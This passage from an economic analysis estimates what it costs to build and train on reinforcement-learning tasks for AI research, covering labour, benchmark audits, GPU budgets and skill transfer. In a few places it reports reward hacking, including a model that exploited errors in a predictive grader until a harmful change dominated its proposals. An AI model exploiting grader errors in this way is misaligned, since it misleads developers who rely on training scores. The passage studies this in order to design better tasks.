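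Part-time help may not solve the problem. Besiroglu and colleagues prefer full-time specialists because a task that covers a long project takes months of careful attention to build. For instance, a training environment for an infrastructure engineer would have to test whether systems work under controlled conditions and also whether they stay secure and keep running when parts fail.

Noise makes research harder to grade than ordinary programming. A bug fix either passes its tests or doesn't, but two identical training runs end with slightly different losses because they start from different random weights. Assume that the standard deviation of the final loss is 0.01, and that a grader compares one run that includes the model's change with one that doesn't. It passes any change that appears to lower the loss by 0.01 or more. The difference between the two runs then has a standard deviation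 of

√2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.014

A change that does nothing will pass about 24% of the time. Out of 64 such changes, around 15 would get full marks, and training would make the model more likely to repeat them. Averaging eight runs on each side reduces the standard deviation to 0.005 and the rate of false passes to about 2%. Most of the extra cost is for chips, but an expert also has to measure the noise before choosing the pass mark.

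A model's judgement about which ideas are worth trying is harder still to grade, because there is no agreed method. A builder could ask the model which of two finished experiments gave the better result. That question has a clear answer, but it covers only ideas that somebody chose to test. A panel of experts could score the model's proposals instead, though the score would depend on who was on the panel, and each expert adds to the cost. Carrying out every proposal would be the most direct test and by far the most expensive, and one failed experiment doesn't prove the idea was bad.

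Longer tasks also cost more to build. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less. Models could complete nearly all the tasks in even the expanded set, so METR has to design much longer ones. Foody expects training tasks to get longer too, eventually taking a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. At $100 an hour, a single blind solve of a 1,000-hour task would cost $100,000 and take one person about six months. Builders may have to check such tasks in parts, or use them without anyone having completed one in full.

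### What audits of existing tasks found

Careful checking does not guarantee sound tasks. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix problems in real open-source software. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 older tasks and keeping those that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

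In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests checks for a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the instruction, so a model that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was not in the instruction. For example, one instruction describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check for fixes to three bugs.

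OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found 82 of them (59.4%) flawed. Impossible tasks would be concentrated in this group, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. At least 16.4% of the full 500 tasks are flawed, and the share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how software first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its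 recommendation.

Both collections are used for testing, but companies make many training tasks in much the same way. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes afterwards, and nothing else breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the proposed changes. These checks prove that the original programmer's solution passes, but not that a different correct solution would. OpenAI traces many of the flaws to this gap, since programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change.

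Tasks that an expert writes from scratch may be cleaner, because the same person can plan the instruction and the tests together. Outsiders can't audit the tasks that companies buy privately, but a researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. McIntyre warns that anyone who builds environments too quickly will "just produce slop," and Huxiu reports that AI companies have blacklisted suppliers after finding messy data.

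A flawed training task can do more harm than a missing one. Tests that reject every correct answer waste the computing power spent on the attempts. If a few attempts correctly guess a detail that the instruction left out, the model learns to guess. Tests that check too little reward unfinished work. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro chose insufficient checking as the most common issue for 9.4% of its tasks.

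Checking is also a large part of the cost. OpenAI kept 500 of 1,699 tasks after three reviews of each, or about ten reviews per task kept. Assuming a review takes half an hour and costs $100 an hour, checking alone costs about $510 per task kept, and at least one in six of those tasks was still flawed. Cutting this cost may not save money overall. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that spending much less than about $500 on a task was already inefficient at 2025 computing prices.

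### One week of an engineer and one of a researcher

The cost of the loss-jump task depends heavily on who does the work. The table assumes 40 hours in total, at $100 an hour for an engineer, which is near the top of the software rates on AITraining.jobs, or $1,000 an hour for a frontier researcher, meaning one who works on the most capable models. The researcher's rate assumes pay of $2 million a year for 2,000 hours of work. Either way, at least two people must share the work, because whoever builds the task can't attempt it without already knowing the answer.

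| Step | Hours | Engineers | Frontier researchers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Choose the skill and the fault | 2 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Build the environment | 14 | $1,400 | $14,000 |
| Write the instruction | 2 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Write the grader | 8 | $800 | $8,000 |
| Solve it blind | 6 | $600 | $6,000 |
| Look for reward hacking | 5 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Adjust the difficulty | 3 | $300 | $3,000 |
| **Total** | **40** | **$4,000** | **$40,000** |

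The researchers cost ten times as much, but few tasks would need them for all 40 hours. If a researcher chooses the fault and does half the work on the grader, and engineers do the rest, the total is

6 hours × $1,000 + 34 hours × $100 = $9,400

The total would rise to $14,800 if no one but another researcher could solve the task blind. An analyst should therefore ask which steps need rare knowledge before applying a researcher's pay to all of them. Perhaps only choosing the fault needs such knowledge in the loss jump task, while nearly every step might need it in a task about which experiments to start.

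Two adjustments pull the figure in opposite directions. Some finished tasks will turn out to be broken, and the sound ones have to carry their cost:

cost per sound task = cost per finished task ÷ share of tasks that are sound

If 30% of tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, the cost per working task rises from $9,400 to about $13,400. Reusing the environment lowers the cost. If 20 tasks share the environment in the table, the 14 hours spent building it come to 0.7 hours per task, and the cost of a task built entirely by engineers falls from $4,000 to $2,670. This is not far above the usual market range, which suggests that the assumed hours are reasonable. However, 20 variations on the same broken training run add little coverage.

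The week also costs the company more than the researcher's pay, because the researcher could have spent it improving the next model. A company that pays someone $2 million a year presumably expects that work to be worth more than the salary.

### The comparison with web text

Web text has cost AI companies almost nothing to collect, apart from licences that some publishers and social media companies now sell. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what companies would have spent if they had paid people to write it. They assume a speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

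$3.85 ÷ (30 × 60 words) ≈ $0.002 per word

At this rate, a 5,000-word academic paper costs $11. Kandpal and Raffel kept the estimate low on purpose, allowing time for typing but none for thought. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at about $86,000, while its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. Even at this low rate, across 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, the training text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself.

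The gap is even wider for research. At $11 each, the roughly 500,000 machine learning papers on arXiv would cost $5.5 million. If we assume the work behind each paper cost $50,000, the total is $25 billion. Universities and employers paid for that work for their own reasons, and AI companies could then train on the results for free.

At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, the price of one $2,000 task would pay for more than 180 papers. The task looks cheap next to the cost of doing the research, which is a fairer comparison, but the companies have to pay for the task and never had to pay for the research. Coding tasks fall in between, because programmers had already written the fixes and tests for their own use. But hardly anyone outside the AI companies has had a reason to break a training run on purpose and write a grader for the repair.

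## Pricing the computing power to train on a task

Once a company has a task, it must pay for the computing power to train a model on it. For an ordinary coding task, most of this cost comes from the text the model generates as it works. A research task also needs computing power for the experiments the model runs during each attempt, and these can cost far more than generating the text.

### The cost of generating the attempts

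Mechanize published a calculation for coding tasks in August 2025. It starts from $15 per million tokens, the price customers then paid for output from the AI model Grok 4. Mechanize treats this price as the true cost of generating text because a company that uses its chips for training can't use them to serve customers.

The next input is the length of an attempt. A task in SWE-bench Verified took about 20,000 tokens, but attempts at the newest training tasks already averaged around 100,000. Epoch AI had observed lengths growing fivefold a year, which would bring them to 500,000 by mid-2026. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trained it with 64 attempts per task. One use of a task therefore costs

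500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480

Companies also use the same task in several training runs, some of them only for research. Five uses, which Mechanize considers a conservative assumption, cost $2,400 in computing power. With the shorter attempts of August 2025, the same calculation gives $96 per use and $480 for five. The $480 matches the minimum of about $500 that Mechanize thought companies should spend on building a task at that time.

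The $480 estimate could be too high, because the selling price includes a profit margin and a company with idle chips loses no sales by training on them. Part of each transcript may also be output from tools, which the model only has to read. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the computing power needed to adjust the model's weights after the attempts.

Mechanize, which sells tasks, concludes that companies should raise their spending on tasks and on chips in proportion, because each is worth less without enough of the other. A simple example shows the logic. Suppose that half of all $100 tasks teach the model something useful, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks (all assumptions). Then

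cost per useful task = (price of the task + cost of the chips) ÷ share of tasks that are useful

If the chips cost $2,400 per task, a useful task costs $5,000 at the cheap end of the market and about $3,800 at the expensive end. If the chips cost only $100 per task, a useful task costs $400 at the cheap end and $1,200 at the expensive end, so the cheap tasks are the better buy. Higher-quality tasks are therefore worth paying for when training is expensive. But once 90% of tasks are useful, paying more can't raise that share by much, so spending on tasks should keep pace with spending on chips only if models also learn more from the tasks that cost more.

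Mechanize also predicted that within about a year AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their flagship models. The usual price of $200 to $2,000 in early 2026 and Mercor's example of $2,000 in mid-2026 were still lower than that. Exclusive rights would bring many tasks into the predicted range, but outsiders don't know how many companies bought them.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, puts the computing cost of training on a hard coding task at around $10 to $1,000. Greenblatt assumes 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's five uses add up to 320 attempts, which is within that range, so the two estimates differ mainly in the cost of one attempt. An attempt of 500,000 tokens costs $7.50, while Greenblatt's $1 would pay for only 67,000 tokens at the same price. Greenblatt is unsure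 of the exact numbers but thinks it could be reasonable to spend roughly as much on a task as on the computing power to train on it, to within a factor of ten. This supports Mechanize's argument, and Greenblatt has no tasks to sell, since Redwood is a non-profit that works on AI safety.

A reader replied on the Redwood Research site that the estimate was 10 to 100 times too low. The reader assumed 100 training steps with about 100 attempts each, or about 10,000 attempts in total, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at Greenblatt's prices. But a training run normally spreads its attempts over many tasks, so this looks more like the cost of a small run than of one task.

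### Experiments inside each attempt

All these estimates price the model's text and assume that carrying out its actions costs nearly nothing. That is reasonable for a bug fix, because the tests usually run in seconds. But in machine learning, running the model's code often means training another model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 196 seconds per run of an agent's code on MLE-bench tasks, and an agent may run its code many times in one attempt.

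Larger experiments cost much more. Assume that each attempt takes 8 hours and occupies 8 GPUs, the chips that train models, at $2.50 an hour each:

64 attempts × 8 hours × 8 GPUs × $2.50 = $10,240

Five uses of the task cost $51,200. The text adds only $480 per use at Mechanize's rate. Even one use costs more than the $9,400 estimated earlier for engineers and a frontier researcher to build the loss-jump task.

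The cost depends as much on the price of a GPU-hour as on the number of attempts. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) budget $14.21 an hour for a B200, a newer and faster chip. At that price, one use would cost about $58,000 if the attempts still took 8 hours, though they would probably finish sooner.

Public research tasks need anything from one small GPU to a full machine. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists the memory and time that various task collections require, and *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) describes 8-hour attempts on machines with one to six H100s, a common type of training GPU. The last column of the table below gives the cost of 64 attempts at $2.50 per GPU-hour, assuming each attempt uses all its time.

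| Collection | Hardware for one attempt | Time | GPU cost of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MLGym | 640 GB of GPU memory, or eight 80 GB GPUs | 30 minutes | $640 |
| RE-Bench | One to six H100s | 8 hours | $1,280–$7,680 |
| PaperBench | One 24 GB GPU | 12 hours | $1,920 |
| MLE-bench | One 24 GB GPU | 24 hours | $3,840 |
| ResearchGym | One 12 GB GPU | 12–24 hours | $1,920–$3,840 |

The last three figures are probably too high, because small GPUs are cheaper to rent. Experiments at a leading AI company can be far larger than any of these. If one attempt needed 1,000 GPUs for a day, it would cost $60,000, and 64 attempts would cost $3.84 million. At that price, a company would need far fewer attempts or much smaller experiments.

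### Attempts that teach the model nothing

The number of attempts a company can do without depends on the difficulty of the task, because GRPO and similar algorithms learn nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a group with at least one success and one failure is

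1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls the other groups "silent". Dividing the $10,240 by the chance that a group is mixed gives the average cost of each group the model learns from. With 64 attempts per group, that cost is about $14,000 at a pass rate of 2% and $165,000 at 0.1%.

When each attempt is expensive, researchers tend to run smaller groups of attempts. Zhou and colleagues used groups of four, and Lin and colleagues used groups of eight. The table shows how much more the pass rate matters when groups are smaller.

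| Pass rate | Mixed group, 4 attempts | Mixed group, 8 attempts | Mixed group, 64 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 68% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | Almost 100% |

Easy tasks waste attempts in the same way, so a pass rate of 90% gives the same chance of a mixed group as 10%. In the 8-GPU example, one attempt costs $160 and a group of four costs $640. Getting a mixed group of four therefore costs an average of about $940 at a pass rate of 25% and $8,200 at 2%. Adjusting the difficulty is cheap by comparison, at three hours or $300 of an engineer's time in the earlier estimate of the human work.

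A company can also keep making attempts until it has at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts this takes:

1 ÷ (p × (1 − p)) − 1

This comes to 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, about 10 at 10%, 50 at 2% and 1,000 at 0.1%. If each attempt costs $160, a task with a 0.1% pass rate would cost $160,000 before the model learned anything from it.

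Some training methods discard silent groups, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the company has already paid for the attempts by then. Its method predicts the pass rate beforehand and skips tasks that look too easy or too hard. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead makes hard problems easier by giving the model the first part of a correct solution. Giving more of the solution usually raises the pass rate. In the loss-jump task, for example, the attempt could begin after an engineer has ruled out a faulty chip. Both methods come from work on training models to reason, where attempts are much cheaper than in AI research.

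Partial credit also helps, because attempts that all fall short can still get different scores. Zhou and colleagues gave some credit for a valid entry to a Kaggle-style contest, and more for beating the median or reaching a medal. Their largest model then won medals in 27.3% of the test contests, compared with 13.6% when they gave credit only for correct formatting and a gold-medal result. The formula for mixed groups doesn't apply to such finely graded scores, which rarely tie exactly but may differ only because of random noise in the training runs.

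### How researchers have made the experiments cheaper

Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models on machine learning engineering. Most used Kaggle contests, which need little hardware, and models small enough to train on a few GPUs.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) ran many attempts in parallel and updated the model as results came in. In ten minutes, a machine can finish 600 one-second attempts but only one ten-minute attempt, so the fast attempts had far more influence on the model. On one text classification contest, the model settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored worse than slower ones. Multiplying each update by the length of the attempt removed this bias.

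*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) rewards improvement per unit of time. It tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a challenge to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. For the same time budget, the method gave a lower loss than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Another way to save time is to train on single steps. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) recorded 10,000 attempts by another model and saved the state of the work at many points. During reinforcement learning, their model took one step from a saved state and received a score for it. On ten unseen tasks, it improved the starting program's results by an average of 15.9%, compared with 2.9% when they trained it on whole attempts. *AceGRPO* (2026) also trains on single steps, and picks starting points of suitable difficulty. Its 30-billion-weight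 model won medals in 51.5% of the contests in MLE-bench's easiest set. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) divides the work into drafting, improving, debugging and combining solutions.

Training on single steps suits some research poorly, though. The scoring in *ML-Agent* rewards an edit that immediately improves the result, but gives no reward for a useful check. In the loss-jump task, replaying a batch on another chip would earn zero even if it identified the fault.

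Zhou and colleagues kept whole attempts but used smaller datasets. The original contests averaged about 4 million examples each, while the new AI-written tasks had 50 to 200. This cut the time to run the code from 196 seconds to 14. If each of the 100 training steps involved 64 attempts, and each attempt ran its code the maximum of 20 times, the total running time would fall from about 7,000 GPU-hours to 510. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the cost would fall from $17,400 to $1,300.

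The largest savings came from predicting results without running most of the experiments. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict scores from the agent's code. They ran the experiments for about 10% of the groups and used the results to correct the predictions. Training their two models this way took 286 and 349 GPU-hours, compared with 883 and 1,174 when they ran every experiment. Both models scored slightly higher than the versions trained only on real experiments. Training on uncorrected predictions produced worse models than training on real results.

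Lin and colleagues applied the idea to the design of language models. Their model proposed changes to a training recipe, and a second model, GPT-6 Sol, predicted how much each change would lower the loss. The researchers estimated that testing 25,600 proposals by experiment would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. They instead ran 200 experiments, which together with the predictions cost about $40,000.

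Models can learn to exploit errors in the predictions, which is another form of reward hacking. In one case, GPT-6 Sol wrongly predicted that a harmful change to one family of models would help. Without new experiments to correct the mistake, the change grew from 30% to 79% of the trained model's proposals for that family. By the end of that training, GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals only 37% of the time, worse than chance. When Lin and colleagues regularly tested the most promising proposals and gave GPT-6 Sol the results, it picked the better one 61% of the time.

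Collecting enough real experimental results can itself be expensive. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used over 2,600 records of experiments that had taken more than 171,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $430,000 at $2.50 an hour. But the records also improved predictions in other research settings, so a company could spread the cost over many tasks.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) actually ran every experiment, in both pretraining and later training. Each batch of pretraining ideas occupied 1,024 GPUs. Assuming a batch took half an hour, it cost $1,280, and all 68 batches cost about $87,000. The average result improved, but the best result in each batch did not. By the end, 119 of the 128 pretraining ideas in a batch were versions of the same two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. In later training, average accuracy rose from 25.3%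 to 34.3%, partly because failed programs counted as zero. The original program scored 48.0%, so most of the money was spent on ideas that made results worse or didn't run.

| Experiment | Model size (weights) | Training tasks | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chai and colleagues | 7 billion | 9 | 8 A100s | 15.9% average gain on 10 unseen tasks |
| Yang, He-Yueya and Liang | 3 billion | 12, trained separately | 8 A100s for 1–3 days per task | Beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average, on the training tasks |
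| *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* | 30 billion | 2 | 256 or 1,024 GPUs per batch | Better average ideas, no better best ideas |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8, 14 and 30 billion | 848 | One H200 per task | Medals in 23–27% of 22 contests, up from 14–18% |
| Yang, Sarwar and colleagues | 4 and 9 billion | Kaggle contests | 286 and 349 A100-hours | Average rank rose from the 7th and 10th percentiles to the 16th and 22nd |
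| Lin and colleagues | 27 billion | 40 | B200s, 200 real experiments | Better average proposals than GPT-6 Sol on unseen tasks |

A100s and H200s are also GPUs for training models. The gains are encouraging, but several of the tests were small. In a test with 22 contests, a rise from 13.6% to 22.7% means going from three medals to five. The number of training tasks may matter more than these totals suggest. When Liu, Chai and colleagues increased the number of tasks from three to nine, the gain on unseen tasks rose from about 3% to 16%.

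### From small experiments to large ones

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 64 half-hour attempts on one GPU cost $80, compared with $3.84 million for the 1,000-GPU experiment above. Much of the computing cost of automating AI research therefore depends on whether a model can practise on small experiments and apply what it learns to large ones.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that some of what models learn on small tasks carries over to larger ones. In training, the models worked with tiny datasets and had 90 seconds for each run of their code. In the test, they worked on full-size Kaggle contests with a four-hour limit, and won more medals than before training. But the improvement depended on the software that ran the agent. With a program called AIDE, the largest model won no more medals after training. Even full-size Kaggle contests are small, since each needs only one GPU.

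Lin and colleagues tested a different kind of change by leaving one family of language models out of training. Showing the untrained model records of experiments on other families didn't improve its proposals for the omitted family. After reinforcement learning on those other families, it made much better proposals and beat GPT-6 Sol. The skill of choosing experiments seems to have carried over to the omitted family better than the individual results did.

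But these language models were tiny by the standards of leading companies. One of the experiments trains a model with 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens. The usual approximation is six operations per weight per token:

6 × 486 million × 8 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 operations

Assuming a frontier training run uses 10^26 operations, it would be about 4 million times larger. Habits such as changing one setting at a time or repeating a run to measure noise should still be useful at that scale, but specific findings may not be. For example, in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that GRPO gave better results without two of its standard parts, one of which limits how far each update can move the model. That may hold only for short runs, in which instability has little time to build up.

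Some problems hardly arise in small experiments. A builder can make one GPU out of eight return wrong numbers, and a model can learn to find the faulty one by testing each in turn. With thousands of GPUs, the same search could take days while the rest of the machines stand idle, so an engineer has to decide which to test first and whether to keep the run going in the meantime. None of these experiments tested whether practice with eight GPUs teaches a model to make those decisions.

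## How much commercial training teaches AI research for free

Companies already train their models on coding, mathematics and office work because customers pay for those abilities, and some of what the models learn is also useful for AI research. An estimate of the cost of training models for AI research will therefore be too high if it includes all of this training, and too low if it assumes that a model that codes well will automatically be good at research.

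### Crediting shared skills

Training counts as free here if the company would have paid for it anyway. If a company buys 5,000 coding tasks to improve a coding assistant, and would have bought them even with no interest in automating research, none of the cost counts as spending on AI research. If it buys another 1,000 because its own researchers want a better assistant, the cost of those 1,000 does count.

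To work out the credit, an analyst lists the skills that a research task needs and estimates how many practice tasks would teach each one from scratch. The analyst then estimates what share of each skill commercial training already supplies, and adds up what is left:

tasks to buy = sum over all skills of [tasks needed from scratch × (1 − share covered)]

The table gives a rough judgement of which skills fall on each side.

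| Phase | Commercial training covers much of | Left for AI research to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Summarising evidence, drawing up budgets | Judging which ideas will work, dropping weak projects |
| Design | Searching the literature, writing specifications | Planning experiments whose results are noisy |
| Build | Writing, testing and repairing code | Finding errors that spoil training without crashing the program |
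| Run | Using the command line, reading logs | Handling faults that appear only with thousands of chips |
| Analyse | Statistics, charts, spreadsheets | Telling a real improvement from chance |
| Communicate | Reports, slides, status updates | Little |

Debugging a data pipeline is mostly ordinary software work. The pipeline is a chain of programs that collects web pages, removes duplicates and splits the text into tokens. Suppose it produces a fifth less text after an update. An engineer traces the loss to a filter that now drops every page containing an accented letter, repairs the filter and adds a test. Customers pay for this kind of repair every day. They seldom need someone to notice that a batch of text that passed every software check is repetitive enough to harm the model.

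Launching a large training run is more specialised. Writing the configuration and reserving the chips resemble other work on large computer systems. But someone also has to divide the model among thousands of chips, predict whether it will fit in their memory, and decide within hours whether to stop the run if the loss looks odd.

Choosing which idea to scale up has the least in common with commercial work. A team might try 20 ideas on small models, find three that look promising, and have enough chips to test only one at full size. The choice depends on whether an improvement in a small model will also appear in a large one, and on what else the team could do with the chips.

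All the numbers in the next table are assumptions, with 1,000 practice tasks needed from scratch in each case.

| Research task | Skill | Tasks from scratch | Share covered | Tasks to buy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Debug a data pipeline | Read and repair code | 400 | 95% | 20 |
| | Write tests | 300 | 90% | 30 |
| | Handle very large files | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| | Recognise text that harms training | 100 | 20% | 80 |
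| Launch a large run | Write configurations and scripts | 300 | 90% | 30 |
| | Reserve and manage chips | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| | Divide the model, estimate memory | 200 | 40% | 120 |
| | Spot early faults, decide when to stop | 300 | 10% | 270 |
| Choose an idea to scale up | Read earlier results | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| | Estimate the cost of a test | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| | Predict what survives at scale | 400 | 5% | 380 |
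| | Compare with other uses of the chips | 400 | 5% | 380 |

The company has to buy 170 tasks for debugging, 480 for launching and 830 for choosing, so commercial training covers 83%, 52% and 17% of the need. Suppose a debugging task costs $4,000, the earlier figure for a task built by engineers. A launching task costs $9,400 because it needs some help from a frontier researcher, and a choosing task costs $40,000 because researchers do all the work. At these prices, all 3,000 tasks would cost $53.4 million, and the 1,480 the company has to buy cost $38.4 million. Commercial training supplies 51% of the tasks but saves only 28% of the money, because it mostly covers the skills that are cheaper to teach.

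Research tasks also share skills with each other. If practice at estimating how much memory a launch needs also teaches a model to estimate the cost of testing an idea, the company can drop the 50 tasks in that row and save another $2 million.

A model can have most of the skills a task requires and still usually fail at it, so the share of skills covered is not a success rate. For example, a model that performs each of three launching skills correctly 95% of the time and the fourth 30% of the time will get all four right in about 26% of launches (0.95³ × 0.30), assuming the errors are independent.

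Some evidence supports the low figure of 5% for predicting what will work. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, models ranked proposed changes to a small training recipe by how much each would help. The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the real results, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. Raising a model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. Showing it records of earlier experiments on the same recipe, with effort still low, improved the correlation to 0.89. In a comparison of 13 models, even the worst one with records (0.64) did slightly better than the best one without (0.62). Records from other recipes helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73. General ability therefore seems to be a poor substitute for past results, at least with training recipes this small.

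Researchers have also trained models directly to predict which of two research ideas will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of past ideas and gave it a tool for looking up papers. The resulting system picked the better idea 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembled 11,488 such pairs from public leaderboards to train small models. Neither dataset includes ideas that researchers rejected without testing.

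### Experiments with software and office work

Transfer experiments can replace some of the guesses about coverage. Researchers usually train a model on one kind of work and test it on another, both before and after the training.

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and Chen describe a large experiment by Surge AI, a company that sells training tasks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts, with eight attempts at each task. They tested it on six benchmarks that had no tasks in common with the training set, and all six scores rose. On SWE-Bench Pro, which closely resembles the training tasks, the score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. On Terminal-Bench 3, which consists of long command-line jobs in seven fields, including machine learning, the model solved 1 of 74 tasks before training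 and 8 of 66 afterwards. On SWE-Marathon, where projects last for hours and some involve machine learning engineering, it went from 1 to 5 out of 20, which is not statistically significant by itself. Machine learning makes up only part of Terminal-Bench 3 and SWE-Marathon, so these scores don't show how much the model improved at AI research.

Comparing attempts from before and after training gives a better idea of what carried over. On one benchmark, the untrained model's median failed attempt already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. After training, the model was better at meeting every requirement and at checking its work. One project required a decompression program but included no compressed files to test it on, so the trained model wrote a compressor to make some. Because the model already had most of the relevant knowledge, Mehta and colleagues conclude that it learned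 how to finish work. Someone debugging a data pipeline needs the same habits. But every training task came with a precise specification and a hidden grader, which a team choosing between research ideas doesn't have.

Office work may teach some of these habits too. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, also at Surge AI, trained a smaller model on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and its solutions added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. However, before the reinforcement learning, the model had been trained to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by Kimi K2.6 at the same tasks, so it may have picked up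 some of these habits from Kimi. Ritchie and colleagues also trained only one model, once, and did not compare office training with an equal amount of software training.

Other experiments show that transfer depends on the kind of coding task used in training. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that training on short, self-contained programs barely improved a model's ability to fix problems in whole software projects. Training it to write documentation for such projects helped more. Longer, more complex tasks transferred best. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 10,300 software engineering trajectories and raised its score on command-line tasks from 47.0% to 50.0%.

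As with the Kaggle-style contests, the measured gain can depend on the software that runs the agent. In *CoTrace* (2026), one trained model solved 24.7% of a set of software problems with a standard agent program and 35.0% with one developed alongside the model. A company checking which research skills it can get for free should therefore test the model in the software its research agents will use.

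### When training on one task makes others worse

Transfer was much weaker when researchers trained small models in a single environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues trained a model in one of five environments at a time and tested it in all five. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for a model with 7 billion weights.

| Training environment | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
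|---|---:|---:|
| WebShop, an online shop | +58 | +5 |
| SearchQA, questions with a search engine | +15 | +6 |
| TextCraft, a crafting game | +47 | +7 |
| ALFWorld, household chores | +65 | +3 |
| BabyAI, a grid world | +22 | −3 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment it trained in and about 3 points in the others, or 8% as much. After training in the grid world, its score in the online shop fell from 29% to 10%.

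Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta found that training a model in one environment did more harm than good to its performance in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), they trained a model with 8 billion weights in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. When they first gave the model examples from three of the environments, so that it would have some success to build on, all 12 scores outside the training environment fell. Training on household chores raised success at chores by 61 points but cut success in a simulated science laboratory from 18% to 10%. The share covered in the crediting formula can therefore be negative if commercial training weakens a skill that research needs.

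A training environment's resemblance to real life mattered little. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved the model's other skills better than the household simulation did. Liu, Guan and colleagues think it helps when an environment requires long plans and gives the model a lot of information to sort through. As a partial test, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model saw during training, and the model's average score in other environments improved.

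These results probably understate how well commercial training transfers. AI companies train much larger models on many kinds of tasks at once, and Xi and colleagues got better overall results when they mixed environments. Mehta and colleagues' model was more than a hundred times larger than the models behind these results and trained on far more varied work, so we can't tell from these experiments whether its size or its varied training made transfer stronger.

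### Mathematics and the role of pretraining

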